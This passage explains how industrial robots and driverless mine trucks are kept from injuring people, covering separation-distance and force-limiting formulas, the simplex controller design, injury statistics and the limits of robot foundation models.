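An Australian prosecution over the 2024 death of a 27-year-old warehouse worker involves unproven allegations about both interlocks and lockout. In *Department store and robotics supplier charged after warehouse fatality* (2026), WorkSafe Victoria alleges that the retailer Myer had no interlocked barriers at the entrances to the area where its robots ran. The regulator also alleges that Myer and the supplier, GeekPlus Australia, failed to ensure that people entered only when the robots had no power.

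A machine that has stopped may not be safe to approach, because it may start again. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that lost communications and stopped as their protocol required, much as a driverless taxi enters a minimal risk condition. When two operators went to recover the trucks and tried to board, the trucks drove forward. WorkSafe WA advised mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable on site.

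### How far away a person must stay

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors, such as laser scanners, that slow or stop the robot when someone comes too close. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, also known as ISO/TS 15066, set out this method for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed it, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. The robot must begin to stop before the gap falls below:

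S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the robot moves straight towards the person at speed v, takes time T_r to react and time T_s to stop, and brakes evenly. The usual assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so:

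S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s)

S_r = v × T_r

S_s = v × T_s / 2

With a speed of 1.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and 0.35 metres for the three allowances together:

S = 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 1.60 metres

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Stopping time (s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
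| As above | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| Slower, with the same brakes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Heavier, so slower to stop | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.01 |
| Slower to detect people | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.84 |

A robot that slows down as someone approaches can let them come much closer. Slow detection is a problem because the person and the robot both keep moving until the robot reacts.

The formula can be applied without software that recognises people, because a scanner can treat anything that enters the area as a person. But boxes have to enter the area around a robot that handles them. If the scanner ignores boxes, it may also ignore a person carrying one, as the man in Goseong was.

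The same reasoning explains why the mine truck could not rely on its sensors alone. If the truck and the water cart were travelling towards each other at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), and the truck took one second to react and then braked at 3 m/s², it would cover 32 metres before stopping. A cart that did not slow down would cover 52 metres in that time, so the truck would need 84 metres of warning. Vehicles on a haul road pass much closer than that, and a truck that stopped for all of them would hardly move. It also needs information about where the other vehicles are going, and their drivers have to know where it will turn.

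### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact too weak to cause serious injury. A simple model treats the body as a spring:

Peak force = v × √(μ × k)

Here v is the speed of impact and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ is m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. Suppose a chest has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg, and can safely take a brief blow of 280 newtons. A robot arm with an effective mass of 20 kg could then move at up to 0.48 m/s, and an arm with an effective mass of 200 kg at up to 0.31 m/s.

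This calculation applies to a person who can recoil from the blow. Someone trapped against a conveyor belt feels the force for as long as the motors push, so the robot must also detect the resistance and release them. Limiting the arm's force does not make an attached blade or welding torch safe.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody can fully check. It adds a second controller simple enough for engineers to verify, such as one that only brakes. Many times a second, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if the complex one took the worst possible action. If not, the simple controller takes over.

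Suppose a robot arm is moving at speed v towards the edge of its permitted area, a distance d away. It can accelerate at a and brake at b, and the monitor checks it every T seconds. The complex controller may stay in charge only if:

d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms are the furthest the arm could travel before the next check. The last is the distance it would then need to stop. With v = 1.5 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 3.75 m/s² and T = 0.05 seconds, the simple controller takes control 0.42 metres from the edge. The result is the same whether the complex controller is a fixed program or a neural network.

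The guarantee depends on measurements and assumptions that may be wrong. A truck on a wet road may brake only half as hard as the monitor assumes, which doubles its braking distance. Stopping may also be unsafe if the robot is holding someone against a wall. The simple controller must also be switched on. Volvo's emergency braking could have played a similar role in the Uber crash, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

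### Injuries from factory robots

The death counts are small and rough. Layne searched official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and believes that this missed some cases. Such searches can also include unrelated deaths. A similar list in *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, includes an employee who died of natural causes. Deaths rose only from 19 in the first half of Layne's period to 22 in the second, although companies worldwide were installing far more robots each year by the end. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but Layne did not calculate a rate.

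*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 injury claims. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, and those for injuries that kept people off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. The researchers suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they had no reliable count of workers, so they could not rule out that the drop came from fewer people working near robots. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as back strain from lifting parts, which fences and sensors would not prevent.

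Sanders, Şener and Chen studied more serious accidents in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) and found 77 in US reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. The researchers call for sensors that detect individual limbs, since a sensor that detects only a whole body may react too late to save a hand.

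Industrial robots injured or killed 355 people in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, of whom 29 died, according to The Asia Business Daily. South Korea had more robots per worker than any other country in 2021, so the high total does not prove that its robots are more dangerous than those elsewhere.

None of these studies separates robots that use machine learning from other robots. Layne judged that most of the US deaths involved traditional industrial robots, so the figures are weak evidence about the risk from machine learning.

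### Injuries from driverless mine trucks

Driverless mine trucks appear to have an excellent safety record, but much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Caterpillar reports no lost-time injuries in 90 million miles driven by more than 550 trucks, according to the industry site OpenAutonomy (2025). The true rate could still be as high as one in 30 million miles. The figure also covers only injuries attributed to the driverless vehicles, so it depends on how the company assigns blame in cases like the water cart collision.

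Some of the improvement comes from having no driver in the truck to injure. That is a benefit, but it does not mean that the trucks are better at avoiding collisions. Two driverless trucks collided at low speed at a Fortescue Metals Group site in February 2019, as Fully Loaded reported. Injury counts can miss collisions like this, so collisions per hour of driving would be a better test of the software.

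Official injury totals cover the whole mining industry, so they are too broad to show how safe driverless trucks are. WorkSafe WA's *Safety Performance in the Western Australian mineral industry* (2025) lists one death and 591 lost-time injuries for 2023–24. Only 16% of injuries happened in open-pit production and development, so even a large improvement in truck safety might barely change the total. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that the 78 driverless trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes. This shows that the technology works on a large scale, but tonnage doesn't measure safety.

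### Robots run by general-purpose models

Developers are also building foundation models for robots, and can often adapt one model to different machines. Many of these models take camera images and a written instruction and directly produce the commands that move the robot's arm. The robot in Goseong, by contrast, seems to have had little more than a fixed routine and a trigger.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 object-handling models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, speed of response and reliable perception. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in one area rather than in all of them.

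The researchers used a language model to help make the 48,276 individual judgements, which they checked against experts' opinions. Their method was deliberately conservative, so it may have marked some models down because their developers had not documented certain features. The survey measures readiness rather than accidents, so it does not show how often these robots would hurt someone. Its results are still a good reason not to rely on the models themselves for safety.

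General-purpose models make some safeguards harder to apply. Engineers can run a fixed program through its whole cycle and measure where the arm goes, but a learned model may move the arm in a way nobody has seen. Safety standards also require employers to assess the risks when they install a robot, but if a worker can later give it a new task by typing a sentence, an assessment based on moving cardboard boxes may not cover handling glass or knives.

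Companies also want to use these models in robots that work close to people and so can't be fenced off. Distance monitoring and force limits matter more for these robots, and should run on separate equipment that the model cannot override. If the robot relied on a large model that took half a second to detect people, it would need the 2.84 metres in the table instead of 1.60.

Learned models could still make robots safer by recognising a person whom a simple sensor misses, such as a man holding a box. The safest way to use them is to let them trigger extra stops but never cancel one. A false alarm then wastes some production time. A model that could also overrule the scanner might mistake an approaching person for a box and keep the robot moving, which could kill them.
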